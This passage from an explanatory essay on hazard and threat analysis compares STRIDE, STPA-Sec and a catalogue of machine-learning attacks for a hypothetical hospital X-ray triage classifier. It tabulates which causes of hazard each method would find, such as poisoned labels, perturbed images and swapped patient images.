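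But the team still has to explain how an unsafe action could happen, such as why the classifier might label a collapsed lung as routine. If nobody on the team has heard of perturbation, they would probably suggest wrong labels, a damaged file or a faulty scanner, and would miss the attack for the same reason a STRIDE analyst would. STPA-Sec delays the need for a threat list but doesn't remove it. Young and Leveson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to using a threat list to find hazards than to using one to find causes.

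Tools for this kind of analysis also rely partly on past knowledge. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) compares five tools that partly automate the search for causes. Three cover only accidental failures. One of the other two, a tool for aircraft systems called SOT, draws on knowledge from earlier analyses, which gives its users something like a private catalogue. *SAMD* (2026) presents a newer tool that applies STPA-Sec to medical devices containing machine learning. It focuses on attackers who feed a device false data, which in the hospital's case would include altered X-rays.

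A team can also use the loss-first approach to check an analysis it has already done. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a scenario that already had a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The analysis found further causes for the safety case to address, though the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The paper recommends STPA for checking the coverage of existing safety cases, but acknowledges that other systematic methods might find similar causes.

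### Causes found by STRIDE, by lookup and by both

Suppose one analyst at the hospital, who has never studied attacks on machine learning, uses the diagram and STRIDE. A second looks up the 11 attacks in Microsoft's 2019 guidance. A third uses both, and returns to the diagram whenever the catalogue shows that a part is missing from it. The table lists some of the causes each analyst would probably find.

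| Cause | Hazard | STRIDE alone | Lookup alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the supplier mislabels images | Low rank or false alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An impostor sends images under the supplier's name | Low rank or false alarms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone resends an old delivery that contains mistakes | Low rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone replaces the model's weights | Low rank or false alarms | Yes | No | Yes |
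| Someone swaps two patients' images in the archive | Low rank, and one not yet listed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Junk images fill the archive | Delay | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small change makes an urgent X-ray look routine | Low rank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small changes make many routine X-rays look urgent | False alarms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the public image model | Low rank or false alarms | No | Yes | Yes |
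| Someone gives the hospital a fake copy of that model | Low rank or false alarms | No | No | Yes |
| Membership inference | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital changes its scanner | Low rank or false alarms | No | No | No |

An analyst finds six causes of a hazard with STRIDE alone, and four different ones, plus membership inference, with catalogue lookup alone. An analyst who uses both methods finds all ten, plus membership inference.

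These numbers only illustrate the comparison, because the hospital is invented, each "yes" or "no" is a judgement about what an analyst would think of, and a different selection of threats would give different totals. The table omits the backdoor that needs both a supplier's employee and a scanner technician. It also omits Microsoft's entry on software dependencies, which doesn't identify a cause until somebody finds a flaw in a particular program. A longer catalogue would probably have produced more causes.

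The first row would have appeared twice if the hospital had joined the two lists. The STRIDE analyst would have written "tampering with the training set", and the second analyst would have written "targeted data poisoning". Both mean that someone at the supplier changes labels so that the classifier learns the wrong ranking. The entry point, required access and resulting failure are the same, so the safety team should record them as one cause.

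An impostor who uses the supplier's password and a dishonest employee can both put wrong labels into the training set, but the two threats need separate records because they require different access. A stronger login would stop the impostor but not the employee. A team that merged every threat to the training labels into one record could fix the login and believe it had dealt with them all.

Only the third analyst finds the fake copy of the public image model. This analyst adds the model's publisher to the diagram because of the catalogue's supply-chain entry, and can then apply STRIDE's spoofing category to the publisher by asking how the hospital knows that the file came from there.

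Membership inference threatens patients' privacy, but it doesn't change any ranking or delay any result, so it can't lead to any of the three hazards. The safety team can remove this threat from the hazard analysis if they record the reason and pass the threat to whoever is responsible for privacy.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images have a different contrast from those in the training set. The classifier might then rank some urgent cases too low without any attack. Chockalingam and colleagues describe safety specialists as dealing with unintentional causes and security specialists with intentional ones. STRIDE and the 11 attacks both deal with intentional causes, so neither would lead an analyst to the change of scanner.

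Some lists that security teams use also cover failures that need no attacker. Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy includes such failures, and STRIDE-AI considers unrepresentative data. Microsoft's 2026 guidance tells teams to consider where limits in the training data could cause unexpected failures, even without malicious intent. A team that used any of these might think of the scanner. The hospital's safety engineers should look for such causes anyway, but they could wrongly assume that a long threat list had already covered everything that might go wrong with the model.

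One defence can work against both kinds of cause. If the hospital ran its daily data-poisoning check on incoming X-rays as well as training data, it might notice the effect of a new scanner on the first day.

### New hazards and new causes

The table contains 11 threats, excluding the change of scanner. One leads to a new hazard, nine only add causes to hazards the hospital had already listed, and membership inference does neither.

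The threat that leads to a new hazard is the swapping of two patients' images. The radiologist could open one patient's record, see another patient's collapsed lung and order treatment for the wrong person. The three hazards don't include this because they all concern the order in which the radiologist reads the X-rays. The diagram doesn't show the flow of images to the radiologist, so the swap seems to affect only the ranking. The analyst would notice the new hazard only by following the swapped image to the person who uses it.

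In this example, adding the catalogue to STRIDE yields five more threats but no new hazards. Four of the threats add causes of hazards already identified, and the fifth is membership inference. Adding STRIDE to the catalogue yields six more threats, one of which leads to a hazard the catalogue alone missed. STRIDE has this advantage because a threat with a location is easier to trace through the system, but one swapped image is too little evidence for a general rule.

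The added causes can still change what the hospital does. Engineers may have accepted the risk of a full archive because disks rarely fill up by accident, but an attacker can fill one on purpose during the busiest hour of the week. An attacker can also wait for a dangerous situation that seldom arises by chance, which is a problem for methods such as SAHARA that use a HARA exposure rating. Perturbation adds a cause that tests on unaltered X-rays would not reveal.

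The number of new hazards also depends on how carefully the hospital made its first list. If it had thought only of low ranks and delays, the catalogue's entry on false alarms would have added a hazard too. The swapped images would still have been the only addition if the hospital had listed just one broad hazard, that an urgent X-ray waits too long.
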